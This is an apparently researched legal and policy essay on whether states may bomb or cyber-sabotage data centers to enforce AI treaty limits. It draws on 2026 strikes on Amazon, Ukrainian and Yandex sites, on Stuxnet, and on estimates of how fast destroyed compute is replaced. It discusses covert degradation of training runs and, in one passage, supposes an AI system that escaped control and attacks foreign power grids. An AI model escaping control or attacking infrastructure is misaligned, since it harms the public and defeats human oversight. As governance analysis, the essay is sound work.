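On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, possibly by a drone aimed at something else nearby. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work.

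*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. According to Georgia Tech, a missile hit another, belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, six days later, and at the end of March Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as future targets.

Russia struck Ukrainian data centers in September. A drone hit a Datagroup site in a Kyiv business district and killed four people in the area. Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* reports Russia's claim that Ukrainian military intelligence used the site. Russia's defense ministry later said that two other Kyiv data centers processed data for Ukraine's army, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military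 Command* (2026). The attacks left about 100,000 households without internet access. Ukraine's foreign minister replied that the networks carried alerts about incoming missiles and were "not a military target".

Ukraine retaliated by striking three data centers owned by Yandex, a Russian company that runs a search engine, a taxi service and a large cloud business. Drones hit the center in Sasovo on October 8, the one in Kaluga on October 9 and the one in Vladimir on October 11. Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026) reports that the Sasovo center housed two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trained its AI models, and the Vladimir center housed the third. Ukraine also hit a Sberbank data center on October 14 and one serving the social network VKontakte on October 18 (Cotidianul's *Yandex, „Google-ul Rusiei”, lovită de trei ori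 în patru zile*).

These strikes seem to be the nearest any state has come to bombing an AI training program, although Ukraine did not claim to be stopping AI. The damage spread far beyond the program. Payments, taxis and navigation failed across Russia, and arbitration courts reportedly had to cancel or postpone hearings (Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026)). Some residents could not enter their apartment buildings because their electronic keys stopped working, according to NewsX's *Russians Lose Access to Homes, Bank Accounts, Taxi Bookings and Food Delivery* (2026).

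Ukrainian officials gave several reasons for the strikes. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine always answers in kind. The strikes were also meant to disrupt military planning and communications, according to a Politico report cited in Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*. Zelensky said afterwards that it had become "easier to breathe" on social media because there was less Russian disinformation, but CNA's *Ukraine’s drone strikes on Russian data centres* notes that later reports have cast doubt on this claim.

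### Did the reasons meet the test?

Iran's stated reason for the strikes does not meet the legal test. An attacker has to find out what a building is used for before bombing it, but Iranian television described finding this out as the purpose of the raid. Iran more likely suspected that American forces were using the sites, according to Just Security, which found no public evidence that they were. American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises, so the sites are unlikely to have held the most sensitive material. If nobody was using the sites for military purposes or was almost certain to do so, the strikes broke the ban on attacking civilian objects.

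Moffet and Travers go further and call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. Their conclusion rests partly on the absence of public evidence. That absence is weak evidence about what happened inside the buildings, since armies seldom announce where their software runs. It is better evidence about whether Iran acted lawfully, because the rules required Iran to have good information before it fired, and Iran has published none. Both analyses say there is too little information to judge important parts of the case, including, for Moffet and Travers, the strikes on Tehran.

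Russia's claim that Ukrainian military intelligence used the Datagroup site in Kyiv is at least legally relevant. If it did, the site was probably a military objective, and the dispute would then be over whether the four deaths and the lost connections were excessive. However, the retired Russian colonel interviewed by Sputnik said the strikes were also aimed at infrastructure that supports the economy. On most readings of the law, supporting the economy does not make infrastructure a lawful target.

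Two of Ukraine's reasons, retaliation and disinformation, do not make a data center a lawful target. Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so a Russian attack on a civilian data center in Kyiv does not entitle Ukraine to attack one in Russia. Two AI powers that threatened to destroy each other's civilian data centers in retaliation would face the same legal problem. As for disinformation, Kubo Mačák, an expert on the laws of war, told Politico that hosting bot networks or propaganda accounts does not by itself make a data center a lawful target, as UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia* reports. He thought that storing military intelligence or powering military AI tools might.

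Disrupting military communications would be a valid reason to strike these data centers if the Russian army relied on them. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications offered by both sides. ANNA News (2026) reports that the two specialists think the Ukrainian strikes may have been unlawful because Ukraine had not shown that the sites served military purposes. The outlet is pro-Russian, so its account may be selective. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, also told Politico that the attacks probably broke the laws of war.

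The Sberbank site is the closest match to an unfinished AI cluster, because it was reportedly still under construction (Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* (2026)). A building that is not yet in use can qualify as a military objective only by its purpose, meaning its intended future use. Under the standard in Just Security, it must be nearly certain that armed forces are going to use the building. An attacker would need evidence something like a signed plan for a military customer to move in, not just the fact that computers are generally useful to armies.

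### One target or many?

A data center that serves both soldiers and civilians is a dual-use object. Most lawyers agree that military use can make the whole building a military objective, but they disagree about how the law then treats the civilian servers inside.

If an attacker cannot hit parts of an object separately, the United States and Israel treat the whole object as a single target. They count injuries to staff and damage to neighboring buildings, but not the loss of a data center's civilian servers, when judging whether the harm is excessive. The ICRC and many others hold that the attacker must also weigh the loss of those servers and consider whether a narrower attack would achieve the same result.

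Other lawyers would protect the building more strongly. *Dual-Purpose Objects*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, treats a data center's buildings, servers and data as separate objects. Moffet and Travers argue that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate, since a bomb cannot hit only the military servers unless they are housed separately. This would be a good argument against using a bomb much bigger than the target required. It seems too strict as a general rule, because an army could then protect its most important computers by renting space next to a hospital's servers.

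The ICRC's approach avoids that result without ignoring the hospital, but it is harder to apply because the attacker has to estimate harm to customers it cannot identify. That harm may be smaller than it looks. When the hosting company MiroHost lost its Kyiv data center on September 23, only about one customer in twenty noticed, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia (Interfax-Ukraine, relaying Scientific American). Backups also reduce the military advantage of an attack, since an army's data may survive elsewhere.

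Lawyers generally agree that mere inconvenience, such as a missed taxi, does not weigh against a strike. Attackers must count the death of a patient whose hospital cannot open its records, if they could have foreseen it. Nobody has settled whether they must also count the loss of a service when it has no physical consequences, as was true of most of what Russians lost in October.

### Is data an object?

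Proportionality protects civilian "objects", and states disagree about whether data counts as an object. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, divides national positions into restrictive and expansive readings. Israel takes the restrictive view that only tangible things are objects, while France takes the expansive view and protects civilian content such as bank and medical records. If data is not an object, an attacker who destroys a million medical files has to count only the ruined disks and any physical harm that follows as civilian harm.

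Supporters of the expansive reading argue that the restrictive one no longer fits how people live. ICRC's *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (2026) points out that deleting or blocking data can immediately disrupt essential services. The restrictive reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word in 1977 and is easier for a commander to apply. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* suggests that the type of data may matter, and considers military data, essential civilian datasets and enemy propaganda separately.

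Model weights are data, so the dispute affects AI projects. On the expansive reading, a civilian model's weights are a civilian object, and an attacker would have to count their destruction as harm, even if destroying them was the goal of the attack.

### Industry that pays for a war

The United States also reads "military action" more broadly than most governments. Its statute on military commissions defines a military objective as something that contributes to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". In January 2016, American aircraft bombed a building in Mosul where the Islamic State kept the cash it used to pay its fighters.

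In the newsletter *Ukraine Asks the IMO to Treat Russia's Tankers as Warships*, Boserup describes this as mainly an American position. The experts who drafted the 1994 San Remo Manual on naval warfare considered adding it to the grounds for attacking merchant ships but rejected it. The usual objection is that nearly every profitable business pays taxes that help fund an army, so the definition would no longer protect anyone.

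Ukraine now uses similar reasoning. When it began striking Russian commercial warehouses in the summer of 2026, it said that the businesses supported the war by paying taxes and selling goods the army could use, according to Minval Politika, relaying The New York Times. Michael Schmitt, who also analyzed the data center strikes, wrote in Just Security that the warehouses would be lawful targets if they really supplied parts for drones, as Zelensky said. His argument does not depend on the taxes. The Public International Law and Policy Group's *International Humanitarian Law in Focus* (2025) is more sympathetic to the revenue argument and defends Ukrainian strikes on energy facilities that earn money for Russia's war.

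The war-sustaining view is of limited use for enforcing AI limits. A model still in training earns nothing, so destroying it would not deprive an army of revenue. A large cloud business might earn enough to matter in a long war. But if a government adopted this reasoning, its enemies could use it too. Iran, for example, could have used it to justify its threats against American technology companies in March.

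### Danger to humanity is not a contribution to military action

None of these disputes helps an attacker whose only complaint is that a model might kill everyone. Under the test, the building must contribute to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must bring a military advantage. A laboratory that accidentally builds something lethal is not contributing to its country's military action. Preventing human extinction would be an enormous benefit, but it is not a military advantage in the ordinary sense.

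The same limit applies to proportionality. A forecast of extinction carries great weight under the law on self-defense, but the laws of war allow an attacker to weigh only the expected military advantage against the civilian harm. Bombing at night, when few people are at work, would reduce casualties but would not make the building a lawful target, since an empty civilian building is still a civilian object. The researchers would not be lawful targets either, unless they were taking a direct part in hostilities. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* raises the question of whether staff who keep a dual-use data center running might ever count as taking a direct part.

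An arms factory is a lawful target because it supplies an armed force. A supporter of strikes could argue that armies have always bombed such factories, and that a data center building superintelligence is also making a weapon, whatever its owners intend. The comparison holds if the builder's army plans to use the finished model, but not if the builder is a company that mistakenly believes it is making office software to sell.

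The laws of war therefore treat the two main motives for a strike differently. If the attacker feared a rival's power, evidence that the rival's armed forces planned to use a particular model could make the data center training it a military objective by purpose. An attacker that feared an accident could not make this argument, although that fear was the better ground for claiming imminence.

A data center would be harder to classify if it were running an AI system that had escaped control and was attacking foreign power grids. It would clearly be a lawful target if the host government directed the attacks. If nobody did, lawyers would have to decide whether a computer program can take "military action" on its own behalf, which no treaty addresses.

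### A campus with a small military workload

Many real targets would have both civilian and military uses. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips in one building and uses 98,000 of them to train a civilian model that a treaty forbids. The country's army rents the other 2,000 to plan its supply routes, and a hospital network keeps patient records on separate servers in the same building. Suppose also that the attacker knows all this, though a real attacker would probably know less.

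The army's use probably makes an effective contribution to military action. Whether destroying the 2,000 chips offers a definite advantage depends on how quickly the army could move its software elsewhere. If moving it would take weeks, the advantage is real but modest. The table shows how the rest of the analysis varies in that case.

| View | What the attacker may aim at | Civilian losses it must weigh |
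|---|---|---|
| The building is one target (United States, Israel) | The whole building | Harm to staff, neighbors and patients |
| Civilian parts count separately (ICRC) | The whole building, if no narrower attack would work | The same, plus the 98,000 chips and the hospital's servers |
| Each component stands alone | The 2,000 chips, and perhaps the power and cooling they use | Everything else in the building |
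| Data is an object (added to the ICRC's view) | The whole building, if no narrower attack would work | All of the ICRC's list, plus the patient records and the forbidden model's weights |
| War-sustaining industry counts (United States) | The training chips too, but only if the business finances the war | Harm to staff, neighbors and patients |

On the first view, the strike could well be lawful, and the attacker would destroy the forbidden training run as a side effect of interrupting some supply planning. On the ICRC's view, it would probably be unlawful. At an assumed $30,000 each, the civilian chips would be worth nearly $3 billion, which is a lot of damage for a modest advantage. The attacker could not justify that damage by arguing that the chips were the dangerous part, because their danger to humanity does not reduce the civilian harm counted under the rule.

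If the army moved out, the building would lose its current military use. The attacker would need proof that the army intended to use the finished model, or would have to rely on the American view of war-sustaining industry. The laws of war would offer little other basis for bombing the building, even if the forbidden training run continued unchanged.

The laws of war require governments to take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from attack, and Moffet and Travers argue that they should keep military computing physically apart from civilian computing. In *Data Centers at War*, Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) observe that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers may determine the risk to civilians once fighting starts. A builder that followed this advice would protect the hospital's patients and also make its forbidden model much harder to attack lawfully.

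## Could cyber sabotage enforce limits without bombing?

A government could try to stop a forbidden training run by tampering with the computers instead of bombing the data center. If the developer's state had already broken an AI treaty, sabotage that only delayed the run might be lawful, whereas bombing the data center over the same breach would not be. But the developer could usually start again, and the sabotage wouldn't serve as a warning if nobody noticed it.

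Hendrycks and colleagues would rely more on sabotage than on bombing. They describe an escalation ladder that goes from spying to hidden interference with a training run, then to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centers, which they think are "likely unnecessary". Sabotage need not kill anyone, and a builder that agrees to comply may be able to recover most of what it lost. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so the builder may never learn that anyone interfered. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect some of these attacks to cause little diplomatic trouble.

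These advantages depend on a careful operation against an isolated cluster. An attack that cut the power to a shared campus could kill hospital patients, and if malicious code spread to other networks, the attacker could not plausibly deny responsibility for long.

### When does sabotage count as force?

No treaty specifies when a cyber operation amounts to force. Lawyers usually start from the Tallinn Manual, a nonbinding text that experts wrote for CCDCOE, the cyber defense center in Estonia. The first edition appeared in 2013 and the second in 2017. In the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*, Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, describes how governments have received the manual.

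The Manual treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a physical operation that counts as force. It takes this phrase from the Nicaragua case, where the International Court of Justice used it only to identify an armed attack. Hardly anyone disputes that a cyber operation can be force if it injures people or wrecks equipment.

For other operations, the experts suggested asking how severe the consequences are, how quickly and directly they follow, how deeply the operation intrudes into the target's systems, and whether the harm is measurable. They would also consider whether the operation is military, how far a state is involved, and whether the law normally permits such acts. The political climate, the attacker's record and the importance of the target may matter too. An intrusion into a secret government cluster would be very invasive,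 and probably the work of a state. But delaying the project by a few weeks would hurt nobody, and that should count for more.

Most governments have not said when a cyber operation counts as force. Nearly all of those that have, including Australia, Canada, Germany and the United States, use some version of the Manual's approach. Norway thinks an attack on a country's banks could be force if it caused widespread economic damage, and France does not rule out force without physical effects. Ruining a billion-dollar training run would be a heavy loss for one company, but it would fall far short of the widespread damage Norway describes.

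A state may respond with force only to an armed attack, which most governments consider graver than a mere use of force. The United States does not distinguish between the two. If American operators burned out the chips in a Chinese data center, China could therefore cite the American view to claim a right to respond with force.

### Intervention and sovereignty

An operation that falls short of force may still break other rules. CCDCOE's *Use of force* lists the ban on intervention, the duty to respect sovereignty, and a possible duty to leave other states' critical infrastructure alone. Intervention means coercing a state over something it is free to decide. Sabotage meant to make a state outside the treaty give up a large AI project would fit this definition. A treaty party has given up some of that freedom, at least toward the other parties, so its complaint would be weaker.

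Governments disagree more sharply about sovereignty. France said in 2019 that a foreign state's cyberattack on French systems violates French sovereignty. Jeremy Wright, then the UK Attorney General, said in 2018 that he was not persuaded that sovereignty creates a separate rule for cyber operations. A hidden fault that slowed a training run without pressing the government to do anything might break no rule of international law on the British view, but on the French view the state that planted it would need a legal justification.

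### Sabotage as a countermeasure

The most promising legal excuse for cyber sabotage is that it is a countermeasure, meant to make a wrongdoer comply. Countermeasures must not involve force, but sabotage that falls short of force is not automatically excluded. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024) sets out the other conditions, most of which come from the International Law Commission's 2001 articles.

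The target state must already have broken an obligation. A sincere mistake about this is no defense, although it may reduce the saboteur's responsibility. CCDCOE notes that the standard of proof is unsettled, but courts tend to ask for "clear and convincing evidence". A state also may not act in anticipation of a breach, so when it can act depends on the treaty's wording. If the treaty banned only training runs above a cap, the other parties would have to wait until a run exceeded it. If it also banned unregistered clusters, they could act while the builder was still installing chips.

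Before acting, the injured state must call on the other to stop. This seems to defeat the purpose of covert sabotage. At least five governments, including those of the United States and Britain, think a state may skip the demand in urgent cases. Dias disagrees, but she points out that the demand can be very general and that an earlier collective protest may be enough. A public resolution by the treaty's members telling the violator to halt could therefore serve as the demand without revealing the operation. The Commission's articles also require notice of the countermeasure itself and an offer to negotiate, except in urgent cases. Dias would waive both if they would defeat the countermeasure's purpose, provided the two sides could still settle the dispute peacefully afterwards.

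The sabotage must be proportionate to the injury, which is hard to measure when nobody has been hurt. The other parties gave up their own large training runs in exchange for an assurance that others would do the same, and they have lost that assurance. Delaying the forbidden run seems proportionate to that loss, since it only holds up something the violator had promised not to do. The saboteur must also choose a reversible method if an effective one is available, and must stop once the violator complies.

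Private ownership causes a further difficulty, because a countermeasure has to be aimed at the responsible state. If that state's only fault was failing to restrain a private company, the sabotaging state would have to argue that the company's losses were a side effect of pressing the government to act. It would also remain responsible for violating the rights of other countries whose data was stored in the same building.

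Governments have debated since 2019 whether a state that has not been injured may take cyber countermeasures to help one that has. Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, found that eleven states had taken a position by early 2025, and that only six clearly supported some form of the practice. Parties to an AI treaty might not need to resolve this debate, because they could count as injured themselves. The Commission's commentary treats every party to a disarmament treaty as injured when one of them breaches it, since each party's restraint depends on everyone else's, and a compute cap would work in much the same way.

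Parties could also consent to non-forcible sabotage in advance. Article XII of MIRI's draft lists cyber sabotage among its protective actions, and this is easier to defend legally than the article's provision for military strikes because it need not conflict with the ban on force. Neither consent nor countermeasures would justify sabotage against a country that had never accepted the cap.

### Delay, corruption and destruction

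The table applies these rules to sabotage against a treaty party that has exceeded the cap and ignored a demand to stop.

| Result of the sabotage | Is it force? | Could it be a lawful countermeasure? |
|---|---|---|
| The training run is delayed by some weeks | Probably not | Yes, if it spares other users of the data center |
| The finished model is corrupted | Probably not, unless the faulty model causes physical harm | Doubtful |
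| The chips are destroyed | Yes, if the damage is substantial | No |

Corruption is the most awkward case. Hendrycks and colleagues describe hackers secretly degrading a training run so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expect. This might suit a government that fears a rival's power, but a government that fears an accident should be more worried, because the developers might deploy the model without knowing that anyone had tampered with it. If it then failed in a hospital or a power station, the saboteur could be responsible for any deaths. Corruption is also harder to reverse than a delay, especially if the saboteur never admits to it.

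Destroying the chips by cyberattack would put a government in nearly the same legal position as bombing them, although it would probably kill fewer people.

### Stuxnet

The main evidence about what sabotage can achieve comes from Natanz, the Iranian enrichment plant that Israel and the United States later bombed. In June 2010 a Belarusian security firm identified a program, later called Stuxnet, built to damage centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. Journalists and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has formally acknowledged it.

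The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in December 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. In November, Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, had admitted only that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated the delay to Iran's program at eighteen months to two years, but that other experts, including some inside the government, were skeptical.

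Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, used IAEA figures to argue in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown while Stuxnet was supposedly destroying its machines, and that discovering the malware had helped Iran fix its weaknesses. These accounts can be reconciled, because a plant can lose a thousand centrifuges and still produce more than it did the year before if its operators are learning to run the rest better. The official estimate also depends on how much progress Iran would have made without the attack, which nobody can observe, and the officials who made the estimate had an interest in the operation's success.

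Iran replaced the broken machines within months and kept expanding. It also invested in hackers of its own. American officials blamed Iran for an attack in August 2012 that wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and for a campaign that disrupted the websites of American banks. (Iran had other grievances by then, including sanctions and the murders of several of its nuclear scientists, so Stuxnet may explain only part of this.)

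The best defense of Stuxnet is that it delayed Iran's nuclear program somewhat without starting a war. Sanger reported that one of its aims was to persuade Israel that bombing Iran's nuclear sites was unnecessary, and Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants until 2025. As with the raid on Osirak, the value of the delay depends on how governments used it, and they negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement.

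Stuxnet changed the law little. The first Tallinn Manual's expert group considered it a use of force, and some members thought it had reached the level of an armed attack. *This Means War! (Maybe?)*, a study by the US Army officer Poché, calls the Iranian case "a likely cyberwar salvo". Governments said almost nothing about its legality, and Iran did not tell the Security Council that it had suffered an armed attack. As after the raid on Al Kibar, their silence is weak evidence of what they thought lawful, since no state had claimed the operation. The attackers also could not easily have called it a countermeasure. Iran's defiance of Security Council orders to suspend enrichment might have supplied the prior breach, but breaking a thousand machines looks too much like force to qualify.

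An AI developer might recover from sabotage faster than Iran did. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so they may be able to go back to a copy made before the sabotage if they can work out when it began.

### Secrecy against deterrence

Stuxnet worked for as long as Iran's engineers blamed their own equipment. A developer that blames a bad training run on its own software will try again without learning that it has crossed a red line. To deter the next attempt, the saboteur has to let the developer know that someone interfered and why, but it then gives up deniability and helps the developer find the weakness.

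Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge. A government could announce its readiness in general terms and keep its methods secret, as governments already do with their cyber forces. But a rival has little reason to believe in a capability it has never seen, and a demonstration may show the rival exactly what to repair. Nuclear weapons don't have this problem, because a test proves that a bomb works without making the next one useless.

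*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, lists what a regime based on sabotage would need. Each country must be able to see what the others are building and interfere with it, both within the "breakout time", the time a rival would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. The red lines must be clear enough to monitor, and leaders must be willing to act when somebody crosses them. Barnett and Scher are unsure whether these conditions would hold. Large training runs are fairly easy to notice, but a developer might also make a dangerous system with much less compute by modifying an existing model. If AI could automate AI research, the breakout time might be very short.

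They also point out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival governments to spy on the project and sabotage it. No company could easily meet both requirements, and few governments would knowingly leave their most valuable computers open to an enemy. Hendrycks and colleagues face the same problem because they want developers to protect model weights from theft while states keep the ability to disrupt training.

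Sabotage becomes harder with repetition because victims learn from each operation they discover. Barnett and Scher suggest that the number of usable methods might eventually fall to zero. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the result would be "dangerously unstable". A government that had relied on sabotage to avoid bombing would then have to choose between bombing and giving up.

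A victim may also misread an intrusion. The access needed to delay a training run may look like the access needed to disable the data center at the start of a war, particularly if the army uses the same site. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments agree on an escalation ladder so that nobody mistakes sabotage for preparation for war, and Barnett and Scher suggest emergency communication channels. Both would help, but a government could not use such a channel to explain an intrusion without admitting to it.

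Cooperation could remove much of this difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention joint off-switches, and Barnett and Scher ask what a "palatable and viable version" of planting bombs under each other's data centers would look like. If each party gave the others an agreed way to halt its large training runs, everyone would know the capability existed and nobody would need to break in. The host would have consented, and using the switch would damage nothing. The parties would still have to keep outsiders from misusing the switch and stop a host from secretly disconnecting it.

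## How far would destroying the hardware set an AI project back?

Bombing a data center would probably delay an AI project by months if the builder could buy new chips or rent computers elsewhere, and perhaps by years if it could do neither. The chips are the main uncertainty, because the model's weights, the methods behind it and the people who know those methods would usually survive. No state has bombed a leading AI project, so the evidence comes from cloud businesses in the Gulf, three aging Russian supercomputers and older attacks on nuclear programs.

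### What a bomb destroys

| Part of the project | Effect of a strike | What the builder needs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Destroys many of those in the building | New, rented or salvaged chips |
| Building, power and cooling | Destroys or disables them | Construction crews and equipment, or space elsewhere |
| Model weights | Destroys the copies on site | One copy stored elsewhere |
| Methods and software | Almost none | Nothing, if the code has a backup |
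| Researchers | Almost none, unless they work on site | Somewhere to run their experiments |

A model's weights can survive a strike because they are a file that can be copied to other sites. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. A developer that serves customers from several data centers already has a copy in each of them. An unfinished model takes more space, since the developer must also save the data that lets training resume, but the developer can still send copies to another site. A strike would then erase only the training done since the last copy was sent. A careless or very secretive developer might keep everything in one place and lose the whole training run.

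Methods are even harder to destroy. Researchers publish many of them, and the engineers who designed a training run remember what worked. Few of those engineers work in the data center. The people most likely to die in a strike there are technicians, guards and construction workers, whose deaths would do little to stop the project.

A government can rebuild walls, wiring and cooling largely with its own workers and ordinary industrial goods, but it can't replace advanced AI chips that way. Very few companies can design the chips, and most are made in Taiwan, so a state that has lost access to those suppliers can't solve the problem by spending more on construction.

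The timing of a strike also affects how many chips it destroys. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips and other computing equipment make up the large majority of a data center's capital cost, and that chips typically arrive at the end of construction. A strike on a half-built data center might therefore destroy the building before the chips were delivered, and the builder could install them somewhere else. Early strikes do the least damage and are also the hardest to justify as self-defense.

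### How quickly could the builder replace it?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major operator needs about 22 months to get from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are rough medians that leave out early land permits, and the Emirati figure does not account for the war with Iran. The fastest projects take much less time. OpenAI switched on the first phase of its Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months.

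A government rebuilding in an emergency could waive permits and give the project priority access to electricity, so it might finish sooner than usual. Rebuilding would probably take longer if the attackers had also destroyed the local substation, or if contractors expected another attack.

Once a building is ready, a favored customer can fill it quickly. The Abilene site received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 of them by December. Other buyers may have to wait much longer. Specialists interviewed by the independent Russian channel Dozhd said the queues are so long that even a lot of money hardly helps, according to Jauns.lv's *Ukrainas dronu triecienos cietušo "Yandex" superdatoru atjaunošana varētu prasīt vairākus gadus*.

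Sanctions make destroyed hardware slower to replace. iXBT (2026), a Russian technology site, relayed the newspaper Kommersant's estimates for Russian data centers after Ukraine's attacks in October. Replacing power and cooling equipment takes two to six months, a new building takes about a year and a half, and replacing a supercomputer under sanctions could take up to two years.

Those are forecasts, and smuggling might shorten them. Dozhd's specialists mentioned a Russian supercomputer, MGU-270, whose Nvidia chips reportedly came through Kazakhstan and China. But they said such purchases are extremely difficult and expensive, and that shortages have worsened since then. A smuggling route that can supply one machine might not be able to supply a training cluster of 100,000 chips.

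### Amazon and Yandex after the strikes

Amazon's customers recovered much sooner than its buildings did. On September 15, 2026, six months after Iran's drones struck, Amazon said that it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three Emirati zones (a zone is one data center or a cluster of them). Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that the drones damaged the structures and cut the power, and that water from fire suppression did further harm.

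After losing one zone in Bahrain in March, Amazon began advising customers there to move their workloads elsewhere. According to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, most had done so before a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. In September the company was still replacing equipment in the Emirates, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

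Amazon's experience is encouraging for an AI developer that keeps copies, but a large training run is harder to move than a bank's app, which needs only a modest number of ordinary servers. The training run needs tens of thousands of AI chips, and few companies leave that many idle.

A developer could, however, train on the chips it uses to serve paying customers. A Yandex executive told Forbes in September that every night an automatic system moves the company's servers from answering users' requests to training models (CNews, 2026). A developer willing to lose revenue might therefore resume training well before it had replaced any of the destroyed hardware.

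Yandex lost about 115 megawatts of capacity to Ukraine's drones, according to iXBT. On October 29, Yandex said it had restored all its services. It planned no extra capital spending in 2026 because it had already invested in reserve capacity (72news.ru's *Яндекс объявил финансовые результаты за III квартал 2026 года* (2026)).

As with Amazon, whether customers lost data depended on backups. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Yandex recovered 97.16 percent of the customer data in its cloud. The other 2.84 percent is gone and may amount to roughly 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Vedomosti (2026) reported that by December the company had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files on Disk, its online storage service.

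Replacing the hardware was expected to take longer than restoring services. Kommersant's industry sources thought deliveries could take six months, and that buying many servers before the end of 2026 would be nearly impossible (The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones*). In late November, Russia's digital ministry proposed letting Yandex and the social media company VK pay their 2027 profit taxes and insurance contributions a year late, to free money for rebuilding and protection. The ministry said the strikes had worsened a shortage of computing capacity, according to an anonymous source in Interfax's *VK и "Яндекс" после атак на ЦОДы могут получить отсрочку*.

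The fate of Yandex's AI hardware is less clear. Its three supercomputers run on A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020, and sanctions prevent the company from upgrading them, as Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* notes. On October 16, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* said the strikes would probably set Russian AI back further, because Russia could not easily replace these chips.

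The publication T-Invariant reported that the data centers' cooling system, which uses outside air, had drawn soot into the servers and caused short circuits. Cleaning could take half a year and replacing the ruined chips would take years, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia*.

Yandex contradicted this on October 26. In its first comment on the supercomputers since the attacks, it said they were undamaged and that it had already moved them to new sites, Kommersant (2026) reported. Yandex gave no date for restarting them.

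Yandex had good reason to reassure investors, and no outsider appears to have checked the machines. But the company moved them about two weeks after the last strike, which it probably would not have done if they had needed six months of cleaning. The loss of the chips is therefore unproven. If Yandex is right, Ukraine wrecked the buildings but not the chips, which Russia would have found hardest to replace.

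The largest of the three machines has only 199 servers, according to a 2021 post by Yandex, so moving it was manageable. Salvaging a campus with 100,000 newer chips would take far longer and require another site with enough power.

Owners are also spreading their computing across more sites. Yandex has opened another cloud zone at a separate location, and some Russian businesses are looking at data centers in Kazakhstan (TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*). The Times of Israel reports that the Emirates are considering dispersing a major AI project and putting parts of it underground. A second strike would then have to hit more targets. Iraq's nuclear program similarly became harder to find after the strike on Osirak.

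### Regaining a factor of five

Suppose a strike destroys 80 percent of an AI project's compute and the builder cannot get any more chips. To train the planned model in the planned time, the builder must find methods that need only one-fifth as much compute. If better methods divide the compute needed by *r* every year, the delay is roughly log 5 / log *r* years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time to regain a factor of five |
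|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.3 years |
| Threefold | 1.5 years |
| Sixfold | 0.9 years |

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The range was five to fourteen months, or from about fivefold a year to less than twofold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) found faster progress overall, also with a wide range. The sixfold row is therefore a fast case, but not an absurd one.

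Both papers measured progress in a period when developers had more compute every year. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and a project with one-fifth of its chips left can run far fewer of them. Some improvements may also show up only in large runs. In the threefold case, if losing the chips halved the pace of improvement, the compute needed would fall only about 1.7-fold a year and the delay would double to 2.9 years.

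Destroying an AI project's hardware would delay it longest if all other developers had stopped. If developers elsewhere were still publishing their methods, its builders could copy them and lose less time.

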